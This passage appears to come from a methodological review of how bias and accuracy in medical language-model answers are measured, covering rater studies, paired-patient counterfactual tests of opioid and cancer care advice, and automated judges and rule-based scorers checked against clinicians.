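| Rater group | Ratings that reported bias | Answers in which a majority reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Members of the public | 43% | 21% |

Equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as physicians did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations of illness, while equity experts pay more attention to social ones. Members of the public may draw on their own experience, or report bias out of caution when they lack the expertise to judge an answer.

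Within the public group, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people aged 65 or over. Black participants reported bias in 59% of their ratings and White participants in 37%. A developer could therefore get a much lower reported bias rate for the same answers by recruiting older raters.

The gap between the professional groups almost disappeared on the EquityMedQA questions as a whole, where physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. But physicians reported more bias in answers to a large set of questions written by a language model, while equity experts more often reported inaccuracy and lack of inclusion in answers about health in the United States. Most of the EquityMedQA answers had only one rating from each group. Some physicians rated far more items than others (from 96 to 3,006), so one busy physician's standards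 could have shifted the average.

Raters within a group did not agree closely either, once chance is taken into account. On the mixed set, the published coefficients imply that two physicians gave the same yes/no verdict about 87% of the time, but they would have matched about 86% of the time by chance because they so rarely reported bias. For equity experts, the figures were about 70% and 66%.

On one set of paired questions, the equity experts agreed no better than chance about whether the ideal answers should differ (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.07). Physicians agreed somewhat more (0.28). So the raters often disagreed about whether identity was relevant, and they had to decide this before judging the answers.

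### Bias that raters missed

Pfohl and colleagues also tested whether raters noticed known myths about race. They used nine questions from an earlier study and had five physicians and five equity experts rate each answer. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and White patients' skin differs in thickness, only one rater in each group reported bias.

Most raters also found no bias in answers that recommended kidney formulas with a race term. One answer included a formula labeled CKD-EPI, with a multiplier of 1.21 for Black patients. The real 2009 CKD-EPI equation used 1.159, and 1.21 came from an older equation. The formula was wrong as well as racially biased, and it would raise the carboplatin dose in the example to 488 mg.

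Physicians and equity experts took a median of just over a minute per rating, which is hardly enough time to look up an equation. Raters who notice a race multiplier also need to know that specialists have withdrawn it, but a doctor who trained before 2021 may have learned it as good practice.

Raters can also report too much bias. The forms had no separate questions about other aspects of an answer's quality, so a rater who disliked an answer for another reason may have marked it as biased. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had no correct verdicts to compare the ratings with.

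### Palliative care with the same forms

*Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* (2025) bases automated tests on the tropical disease questions from EquityMedQA. *WHBench* (2026), which tests answers about women's health, has one yes/no criterion for avoiding bias and another for social factors, and its expert panel included gynaecological cancer specialists. EquityMedQA was devoted entirely to equity two years earlier, although WHBench's developers believe they created the first dedicated health equity dimension in a medical benchmark.

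The use closest to cancer treatment is in palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill patients. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in July 2024. After a joint training session, three palliative care physicians, two in Montreal and one in London, rated every answer for the six kinds of bias.

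The team wrote 100 provocative questions, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they have a higher pain threshold. The physicians reported bias in 33% of their ratings, and at least one physician reported it in 55% of the answers. The most common problem was failing to challenge a biased premise. One question was whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, given that pain is natural in old age. GPT-4o correctly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, which all three physicians objected to.

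The 33% does not show how often GPT-4o would give a biased answer in a clinic, because the questions were designed to make it fail. When Young and Matthews gave 17 models neutrally worded pain cases, no difference between patient groups remained statistically significant after correction across all the models. Akhras and colleagues did not have doctors answer their questions, so the rate has no human baseline. They cite research in which doctors with more implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients with metastatic cancer.

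### Studies of breast and cervical cancer answers

The palliative care physicians at least worked from a published definition of bias, but the meaning of the word is unclear in *Benchmarking clinical reasoning and accuracy of large language models on breast oncology* (Odabashian, Basta and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 and Claude Opus, both now old models, answered 273 multiple-choice questions from a professional question bank. Board-certified oncologists specialising in breast cancer then scored the incorrect answers for bias, clarity of reasoning and clinical relevance.

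The conference abstract does not define bias or give a rate for it, so the oncologists may not have meant demographic bias. They reviewed only incorrect answers, and GPT-4 answered 81.3% of the questions correctly. They would not have seen a biased explanation for a correct choice.

*Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (2026) tested eight small open models on questions about the two cancers and used software to measure bias. For gender bias, it used the GenBit score, which measures how much more likely each word is to appear in one gender's context than the other's. A higher score means a greater imbalance.

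This is an odd measure for these cancers. Words such as "cervix" appear mostly with female words for anatomical reasons, so an accurate answer can get a high score. The score could still help identify answers about breast cancer that leave out male patients, but a high score could also reflect ordinary anatomy.

To test for racial bias, the team added a short statement such as "I am African American" to 50 questions. Software then compared each new answer with the answer to the original question, and the researchers treated greater similarity as less bias. They made similar changes for sex, ethnicity and native language. But an answer about breast screening should change if the person asking is a man, and this method would count that change as bias. The method could also miss a difference in dose, because two plans with carboplatin doses of 425 mg and 473 mg would be almost identical as text.

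The models' settings also affect the comparison. Llama 3, which had consistently high similarity, ran without random sampling. The other seven used it, so their answers could change even when the question did not.

Two experts in health communication and breast or cervical cancer also rated 400 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They scored the answers for harm and trust, but not separately for bias. Gemma and Llama 3 had the highest GenBit scores, meaning the most gender bias, yet the experts rated them best at avoiding harm. The experts might have noticed harmful stereotypes, but their scores don't show whether they did.

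### What a single plan cannot show

A rater can object to biased wording in a single plan, but she may need a second plan to notice unequal treatment, as with the two radiation plans for breast cancer. The stated reasons may not reveal the inequality, because a model can give a medical reason for a choice that the patient's identity influenced.

A reviewer can detect some hidden bias without a second patient for comparison if the plan shows its calculations. For carboplatin, the plan would need to give the creatinine level, the name of the kidney equation, the estimated filtration and the target exposure. The reviewer could then recalculate the filtration and find the multiplier. This works for doses that come from a formula, but not for decisions such as whether to mention a clinical trial.

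Comparing two answers can reveal bias that is hard to see in one. Akhras and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, once for a White patient and once for a Hispanic patient. It recommended opioids for both. For the Hispanic patient, it advised the doctor to consider cultural factors and discuss any fear of addiction, which could pass for considerate care if read alone. For the White patient, it named three suitable drugs and explained how to adjust the dose and which side effects to watch for, details missing from the Hispanic patient's answer. All three physicians identified a stereotype, and two also saw a risk of withheld care.

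Raters still need to use judgement when they read answers in pairs. All three physicians agreed that the ideal answers should be the same for 67 of 84 pairs. They agreed much less about whether the actual answers were biased. At least one physician reported bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did so in only 15%.

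## Testing for bias by changing only the patient's identity

In a paired-patient test, researchers give a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's identity, and compare the answers. Raters can read and compare a small number of pairs, and software can compare thousands if the answers are short enough, such as "opioid: yes". The idea comes from hiring studies. As Young and Matthews recount, researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names, and the White-sounding names got more call-backs than the Black-sounding ones.

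### The steps of a paired test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model offers the one-week course of radiation equally often to White and Black women with early breast cancer.

The tester first writes the case without the patient's identity and checks that the medical facts support the same treatment for both patients being compared. Small details in the case can spoil the test. In a pilot, Young and Matthews gave four models pain cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models returned that number every time, so their answers could not have differed between patients. The researchers replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

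The hospital then adds the identity. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) writes this step as

x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j

where x_i is the case, c_j is one added phrase, and ⊕ means that the phrase goes on the end. One of the phrases is "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services." The researchers added one phrase at a time and left the symptoms and vital signs alone. If they had made a patient both uninsured and in need of an interpreter, they could not have told which fact changed the answer.

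Next, the hospital runs each version several times, because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The hospital then compares the two women's plans case by case, so that an unusually difficult case affects both equally.

The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance. A team that compares 33 identities with a control patient has an 82% chance of at least one false alarm, if the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.95³³). The Holm correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. With 33 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0015 to count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

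### Flip rate and noise floor

The simplest result of a paired test is the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs whose answers differ after a change of identity / all such pairs

The noise floor uses the same calculation with nothing changed:

noise floor = pairs of runs of the identical prompt whose answers differ / all such pairs

Suppose the model offers the one-week course to the White woman in 90% of runs. One of her plans will include the offer and another will not in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, which is the noise floor. The hospital then pairs her plans with the Black woman's and finds that 20% of pairs differ.

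Plans differed in 20% of the pairs with one Black and one White woman, but 18% would have differed if both women had been White, so it would be misleading to say that race changed one plan in five. The extra two points would arise if the model offered the course to the Black woman in 87.5% of runs instead of 90%. Even that small difference is uncertain, because with 500 pairs of each kind, the hospital would have counted 100 differing pairs against 90, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +7 points. The hospital would need roughly 6,000 pairs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a two-point excess.

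Young and Matthews found almost exactly these numbers in one of their tests. They stated the patient's race and sex and asked Google's Gemma 3 12B whether to give a strong opioid. The decision flipped in 19.3% of pairs that differed in the patient's identity and in 17.9% of pairs that repeated the same prompt.

Both figures come from runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. When the researchers compared identities on the same seed, only 5.7% of Gemma's decisions flipped, because much of the randomness was the same on both sides. A flip rate should be compared with the floor only when both come from runs with the same arrangement of seeds. Comparing 5.7% with the 17.9% floor could wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more stable.

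The floor also differs widely between models and decisions. Young and Matthews cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who measured floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. In one of those models, decisions about caution with controlled substances were the least stable, at 17.9%, so a study of opioids needs to measure its own floor.

### Flips in both directions

A flip rate doesn't distinguish between patients who lose an option and patients who gain one. If 100 of 500 pairs flip, as in the earlier example, the rate is 20% whether the flips are losses, gains or a mix of both.

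| Black woman loses the offer | Black woman gains the offer | Change in her offer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | −4 points |
| 90 | 10 | −16 points |

In the first row, the model is erratic, but neither woman does worse on average. The middle row is borderline, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the flips were independent. The last row shows a consistent disadvantage that chance could not plausibly produce.

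A model with a low flip rate can still be biased. Suppose that in 36% of cases the model offers the White woman the one-week course in half of its runs but never offers it to the Black woman. In all other cases it gives both women the same answer in every run. The noise floor for the White woman and the flip rate are both 18%, but every flip goes against the Black woman, who gets the offer 18 percentage points less often. The hospital would miss this if it looked only at the flip rate, so it should also compare how often each woman gets the offer.

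### Rewording as a second control

Even a perfect identity swap changes the wording of the prompt, which can itself change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent gender effect comes from this. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them (about 137). When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer in 14.1% (about 130).

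A paraphrase is a stricter control than the noise floor because it accounts for both the randomness of a second run and the model's sensitivity to wording. To keep the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues made each paraphrase change about as much of the text as the swap did. They then repeated an earlier analysis of MedPerturb, a set of medical cases with altered gender and writing style. The earlier analysis had suggested that models were sensitive to both. With the paraphrase control, 5 of 120 tests were significant, compared with about six expected by chance alone if each test used a 5% threshold.

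The control does not hide every effect. When a model had to guess people's occupations from short biographies, the same method found clear gender bias in a consistent direction. The researchers acknowledge that the method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. A model that changes one answer in seven after a harmless rewording also has a reliability problem, even if it treats men and women equally.

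### Opioids for cancer pain in 34 versions of each patient

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest paired test that includes cancer patients. It tested pain relief using 1,000 invented cases of acute pain, half of them cancer-related. The cancer cases included pain from bone metastases, nerve damage after chemotherapy and the effects of radiation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the cases, and two physicians checked them.

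Each case came in 34 versions. The control version mentioned only a "patient", and the other 33 added a race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, employment or housing status, or a combination. Ten models answered ten questions about every version, for a total of 3.4 million answers. For example, the models chose a level of pain treatment from eight categories and rated the patient's risk of addiction.

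These are the average results across the ten models for the cancer cases:

| Output | Control | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended | 79.5% | 84.8% (Black and unhoused) | 77.2% (non-binary) |
| Anxiety treatment needed | 39% | 47% (Black and unhoused) | 38% (White) |
| Stress said to affect the pain | 71% | 90% (unhoused) | 66% (White) |
| Addiction risk, 1–10 | 4.32 | 4.97 (White and unhoused) | 3.72 (high-income) |
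| Expected compliance, 1–10 | 7.02 | 7.81 (high-income) | 4.55 (unhoused) |

The largest increase in opioid recommendations was 5.3 percentage points, and the largest decrease was 2.4. The abstract mentions rates "sometimes exceeding 90%" in cancer settings. Leyfman repeated this figure in a summary for oncologists, *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*. No identity reaches 90% for opioids in the paper's summary table, although the rate may have been that high for individual models. The 90% in that table is the share of unhoused patients whose pain the models linked to stress.

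Changing the patient's identity affected the models' judgements about character and state of mind much more than their prescriptions. The models predicted that an unhoused patient with cancer would follow treatment far less reliably than the control patient, although the symptoms were the same and there was no history of missed appointments to support the prediction. In a full treatment plan, such a prediction could lead a model to rule out a demanding course of chemotherapy.

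Omar and colleagues do not report a noise floor, and the total of 3.4 million answers implies that each model answered each question about each version once. That gap would be serious for a flip rate, but it matters less here because they compared how often each group got an opioid. Random changes between runs go both ways and mostly cancel out over the about 5,000 answers for each identity in the cancer cases. They would seldom move the difference between two groups by more than about 1.5 points, so they can't explain a 5.3-point rise.

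Part of the difference could come from the models reacting to any added phrase, since the control patient had no description. A version with an irrelevant description, such as the patient's favourite sport, would have tested this.

The non-cancer cases help to separate race from housing. The odds of an opioid recommendation were 1.73 times the control's for Black unhoused patients, 1.64 times for unhoused patients of unstated race, and 1.61 times for White unhoused patients. Most of the increase therefore came with the housing label, and race added little. (The 1.73 also sounds larger than it is. Opioid recommendations rose from 37.7% to 41.0%, which is a ratio of about 1.15 in the raw odds. The statistical model compares answers within the same case, which typically gives a larger ratio when many cases get the same answer for everyone.)

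It is also unclear which patients the models treated worse, because Omar and colleagues compared each group with the control and had no correct answers for the cases. They object that the models recommended more opioids for patients the models rated as risky, without a matching increase in follow-up. But for someone with severe pain from bone metastases, the extra opioid might be the better treatment. Low-income patients without cancer had lower odds of an opioid than the control (0.78), but so did middle-income patients (0.72), which doesn't fit a simple penalty for poverty.

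Tests in other specialties found a similar pattern. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with four questions about 100 cases, again in 34 versions. The clearest differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times the control's for Black unhoused patients and 1.49 times for low-income patients. Decisions about endoscopy and further tests varied less.

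*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group (Omar, Soffer and colleagues), tested for bias in emergency care. *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The study tested nine models on 1,000 cases in 32 variations and produced 1.7 million outputs, according to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

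### No disadvantage by race or sex in 17 models

Results on race and sex alone have been mixed for years. Young and Matthews describe Q-Pain, a 2021 set of pain cases on which the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Yang and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with their rewording control. They found five significant demographic effects, but harmless changes to the text produced a matching effect for four of them. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes a 2024 study that found no differences by race or sex in opioid recommendations from GPT-4 and Gemini. The study used 40 real cases, each in every combination of race and sex.

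Young and Matthews ran a broader test in November 2026. They used 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men or women. Each model answered six cases written for the study, and most also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, 20 of which involve cancer pain. The main results combine the cancer cases with the rest. The questions covered how severe the pain was, whether to offer an opioid and, for Q-Pain, whether the dose should be low or high.

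Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. A more lenient correction within each configuration left six significant, all favouring Black patients. One configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The other four concerned pain severity, which the models rated 0.15 to 0.17 points higher for Black patients on a scale of 0 to 10. In human care, by contrast, Black patients get less pain relief.

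The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same White man, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose in 93% of Q-Pain answers and Gemma 3 12B in 6%. Two copies of Gemma with different numerical precision and serving software differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. A hospital that moved to a different server could therefore change its patients' opioid doses considerably, and a bias test run on the old server would not detect the change.

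A difference in treatment tied to race still matters, even if it is smaller than the differences between models. If a hospital picks a model that prescribes high doses, all its patients get them. A racial difference would affect one group every time, and patients in that group could not avoid it by seeing another doctor in the same hospital.

### Labels, names and the case of Greg Baker

Models may have learned to respond cautiously to explicit labels such as "a Black woman", so Young and Matthews also replaced the labels with names, which only hint at a patient's identity. They expected this to reveal lower pain ratings for Black and Hispanic patients. It did not, and the small shift in favour of Black patients was weaker than with the labels.

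The choice of names can also distort the results. In the first part of the study, Gemma rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, who were represented by two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the team had used only Greg Baker, it might have mistaken the effect of one name for a bias against White men.

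A name also suggests a person's age and social class, so a test needs at least two names per group. Young and Matthews used ten for the Q-Pain cases.

### Reconciling the two pain studies

The two pain studies' apparent disagreement may be partly explained by which patient details they tested. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for homelessness, which Young and Matthews did not test. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history caused harmful changes in patients' priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Both pain studies tested race, and both found that any shift was towards more opioids for Black patients.

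The two studies also differed in how small an effect they could detect. Omar and colleagues pooled ten models and 500 cancer cases. Young and Matthews tested each configuration separately, with 150 answers per identity on the Q-Pain cases. In 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid, they could rule out a difference of more than 10 points in 229, but a difference of more than 5 points in only 170. A rise of 5.3 points, like the one for Black unhoused patients with cancer, could therefore have gone undetected in many configurations.

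Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases also had little room for such a rise, because they already offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Omar and colleagues' models started from 79.5% in the cancer cases, so their rate could rise or fall.

The two studies also tested different models. Omar and colleagues finished their study by March 2025, and Young and Matthews used many newer models, although their three proprietary ones were small, inexpensive versions such as GPT-4.1 mini. Young and Matthews think that later training may have removed the most direct forms of this bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) casts doubt on this, because it found that standard reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, made models more helpful but increased the differences between answers to paired patients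 and users. This was partly because the reward model, which scores answers during training, also reacted to demographic cues.

That result concerns open-ended answers, and the same researchers found that multiple-choice tests miss some failures that appear only in free text. Both pain studies collected scores and categories, so the format can't explain why their results differ, but it limits what a hospital can learn from either about whole treatment plans. Akhras and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave different dosing advice for a White and a Hispanic patient, a difference that a test recording only "yes" or "no" would have missed.

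Current models probably have little or no consistent bias against Black patients or women when answering short questions about pain. Labels for housing and other social circumstances do affect some models, changing their judgements of risk and reliability more than their choice of drug.

### An exam test in which 20.3% of answers changed

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions, first as written and then with an added opening that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

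The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, where answers vary between runs, so some of the 1,097 would have changed even if the patient's identity had not. They did not subtract these, though they could have estimated how many there were from the ten repeated runs of each question in their records. When Yang, Levy and colleagues tested a different model on questions from the same exam set, harmless paraphrasing alone changed 14.1% of answers. That figure can't simply be subtracted from 20.3% because the models differ, but it suggests that much of the 20.3% may have little to do with race or sex.

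The added opening also changed more than the patient's identity, because it often gave the age as 45 regardless of the case. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision began by introducing a 45-year-old White man. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, changed its answer for four of the six identities in that case. Age affects which causes of double vision are likely, so the model may have been reacting to the conflicting details.

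Purkayastha and colleagues describe the exercise as a stress test and warn that it doesn't isolate race or sex. They compared versions that open with the patient's identity to a version without that opening, and even the White man's version counts towards the total. To test for unequal treatment, they would need to compare the six identities with one another.

The published rates are also inconsistent. The six models' individual rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36.0%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the average should equal the overall rate of 20.3%. The individual rates probably use a different denominator, but the paper does not explain the difference.

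### Nursing plans with expert review

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, applied both a paired test and clinical review to whole care plans. They used a single scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, but not race. This gave 96 patient profiles, and GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each.

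Two researchers read all 9,600 plans and marked which of eight themes each contained. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for women were 10% less likely than those for men to cover safety management. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 62% more likely than those for middle-aged patients to involve the family. Involving the family may be reasonable for some older patients but patronising for others.

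Two senior heart nurses then scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for safety, completeness and suitability for clinical use. They agreed well, with weighted kappas of 0.76 to 0.81. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women, a considerable gap given the average of 4.55. Plans for rural patients scored 0.22 points lower for completeness than plans for urban patients.

Nurses rated the plans for low-income patients 0.33 points more complete than those for middle-income patients, although the low-income plans might seem poorer from a count of their themes. The number of themes in a plan was therefore a poor guide to its quality. As a possible explanation, Bai and colleagues suggest that the model wrote shorter and more direct plans for poorer patients.

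With 100 runs per profile, random variation probably doesn't explain the larger differences in themes. The differences could still depend on wording, because every plan came from one scenario and one prompt. The paper doesn't state whether the nurses knew which patient each plan was for. If they did, their own expectations about men and women could have influenced the safety scores. The team could have avoided this by removing the patient's identity from the plans before the nurses read them.

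### Tests of cancer treatment choice

Few researchers seem to have run paired tests on the choice of cancer treatment, such as surgery, chemotherapy or referral to a clinical trial. Young and Matthews review earlier audits of pain care, emergency triage, diagnosis, psychiatry and HIV records, none of which concerns cancer treatment. The pain studies are the nearest evidence, but they can't replace tests on cancer treatment. A model that prescribes painkillers equally might still suggest a trial less often for a patient who lives far from a large hospital, or produce a plan that assumes an unhoused patient will not complete six cycles of chemotherapy.

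Such a test could use existing methods. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in how often the model offers the one-week course of radiation, a hospital would need about 680 independent plans per identity. Repeated runs of the same case are not fully independent, so it would also need many different cases. Software could search the plans for the offer. Clinicians could not check all 1,360 plans for two identities line by line. De Almeida and colleagues' oncologist needed an hour and 35 minutes per plan, so the full set would take more than 2,100 hours. Clinicians could instead review a random sample with the patients' identities hidden, and look for differences in the reasons and advice that the software had not been instructed to find.

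## Automated checks and how well they match clinicians

The oncologist in de Almeida and colleagues' study spent about an hour and 35 minutes reviewing each plan line by line. Even much shorter checks take a long time when there are many answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, asked nine models 2,005 questions about cancer care. They estimated that an oncologist who spent two minutes on each question would need about 67 hours to check one model's answers. At that rate, checking all nine models would take about 600 hours.

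Software is much cheaper. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, put the cost of their automated hallucination test at $10 to $15. Researchers can use a language model as a judge, a program with fixed rules, or a check against a database of drugs and biomarkers. (A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that helps to predict which drugs will work.)

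### A language model as judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that LLM judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but agreement varied a lot with the task, the rubric and the judge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used an automated judge to check answers about nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, against their patient-specific criteria. They drew 941 cases from the records of 405 patients and prepared 17,688 criteria. Thirty models answered each case under three wordings of the request, so the judge gave roughly 1.6 million verdicts.

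For each verdict, the judge receives the patient's records up to that point, the request, the model's answer and one criterion. It marks the criterion as met (1 point), partly met (0.5), omitted (0) or wrong (−0.5). The score is the average across criteria times 100, with a minimum of zero. Suppose four criteria for the 58-year-old woman with breast cancer cover radiation, a hormone-lowering pill, a genomic test and a yearly mammogram. A plan that gets the first two right, omits the test and schedules a mammogram every five years scores (1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5) / 4 × 100, or 37.5.

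Separate yes/no criteria for "evidence faithfulness" test for hallucination by checking the answer against the record for invented or distorted facts. When the request listed everything the answer should cover, decision quality rose in 28 of the 30 models, but faithfulness fell in 28. A doctor who asks for a more detailed plan may therefore get more invented details. The study's scale revealed this pattern, which a small panel would probably have missed.

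Three physicians checked the judge on 108 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 80.1% of criteria, and they agreed with one another on 84.0%. On criteria about decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current state, the judge's agreement with the physicians was within 1.3 points of their agreement with one another, so nearly all of the overall gap must come from the criteria for faithfulness and safety. If the sample had the same mix of criteria as the full set, the physicians agreed with one another on about 97% of the faithfulness and safety criteria, and the judge agreed with them on about 89%.

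On faithfulness alone, the judge agreed with physicians 84.8% of the time. An average case had three faithfulness criteria, so if disagreements were independent, a physician would dispute at least one verdict in about 39% of answers. The judge differed most from physicians where physicians were most consistent, including on the check for hallucination.

### When matching either annotator counts

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score chatbot answers to patients. They asked 14 models about 30 treatments, half of them standard and half unproven, and GPT-5-mini scored each five-question conversation out of 12. A conversation counted as unsafe if it scored 5 or less or contained a critical failure, such as an advertisement for an unproven therapy. The unsafe rate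 was 14.4% when the questions went against the medical evidence and 5.1% when they agreed with it.

Two medically trained annotators scored 88 pilot conversations to test the judge. They agreed with each other on 56.8% to 88.6% of conversations, depending on the dimension. Kouzy and colleagues report that the judge matched at least one annotator 86.2% of the time on average. This is a generous measure, as three of the six dimensions show:

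| Dimension | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotator 1 | Judge with annotator 2 | Judge with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guidance | 56.8% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Handling of testimonials | 77.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 93.2% |
| Correcting "as you recommended" | 88.6% | 69.3% | 73.9% | 77.3% |

When two annotators disagree on a yes/no question, any verdict from the judge matches one of them, so the judge looks better the more they disagree. Of the six dimensions, the judge scored lowest on the one in the last row, where the annotators agreed most.

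The judge's kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.56 when it was compared, more fairly, with the scores the team settled on after resolving the annotators' disagreements. The judge was also more lenient, putting 61 of the 88 conversations in the top category, while the annotators put 42 there.

Only two of the 88 conversations were classified as unsafe after adjudication, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well the judge detects unsafe answers. A lenient judge would lower both unsafe rates. The difference between 14.4% and 5.1% could still be real if the judge was equally lenient with both kinds of question, but two unsafe conversations are too few to check whether it was.

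### A scorer with fixed rules

A rule-based scorer uses no language model and always gives the same answer the same score. Anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular rule.

Zhang, Li and colleagues took 1,586 of their questions from NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. The models had to answer in a fixed format with labelled fields. The scorer first repairs small formatting mistakes, such as a misspelt field name. It then checks the basic decision, such as whether to start treatment or first ask for a missing test result. Finally, it compares the details with a reference answer, using a list of synonyms and a minimum overlap in wording.

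For the colorectal cases, the scorer compares lists of drugs using the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's drugs that are in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference drugs that the model named, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer counts as correct if F1 is at least 0.67, the aim of treatment matches and the answer includes no drug that the reference rules out. If the patient received three drugs and the model names only two of them, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, so the answer can pass with a drug missing. But the scorer counts capecitabine as a mismatch for fluorouracil, a closely related drug. The reference is what the patient's doctor prescribed, which may not have been the only good choice.

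Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the scorer's verdicts and agreed with 228 of 245 (93.1%). They saw the reference answer and the scorer's verdict, then judged whether the verdict was appropriate. This makes agreement easier than if they had scored the answers themselves, and automation bias could have raised it further. Both oncologists reviewed 25 of the same items and agreed with each other on 22.

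The sample contained only nine "incorrect" verdicts, and the oncologists agreed with all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite this agreement to support their main finding, that 42.1% of the questions were not fully solved by any model. However, on more than half of those questions, all nine models received "partial" verdicts. One oncologist, who was more lenient about partial answers, would have upgraded all three disputed items to "correct". The 42.1% figure therefore depends heavily on how strictly a reviewer separates partial from correct answers.

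The scorer has labels for errors such as treating a patient before confirming eligibility, but none for invented findings or unequal care. An answer that recommended the right drugs but justified them with a made-up test result could pass.

### A check against a drug and biomarker database

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks recommendations for a molecular tumour board, a meeting where specialists match drugs to the gene changes in a patient's tumour. They built 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer, each with a proposed drug. 200 cases were sound, and the other 300 each contained one of five kinds of error. The evidence came from US drug labels and CIViC, a public database that links gene changes to treatments.

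Their rule-based program extracts the cancer type, stage, gene change, earlier treatment and proposed drug from the case. It looks for evidence that the drug works for that gene change in lung cancer, checks whether essential facts are missing, and assigns one of four labels. The examples here are invented:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Supported | The drug targets the patient's mutation, and she is fit enough for it. |
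| Partially supported | The drug targets the mutation, but she spends most of the day in bed, so an oncologist should review the plan. |
| Unsupported | The drug targets a different mutation. |
| Insufficient information | The case doesn't give her stage. |

One of the five errors is a "hallucinated variant", in which the case presents a gene change as a reason for treatment although the evidence doesn't support this. A test against the patient's record could miss this error because the gene change may actually be in the patient's report. A database lookup is well suited to catching it.

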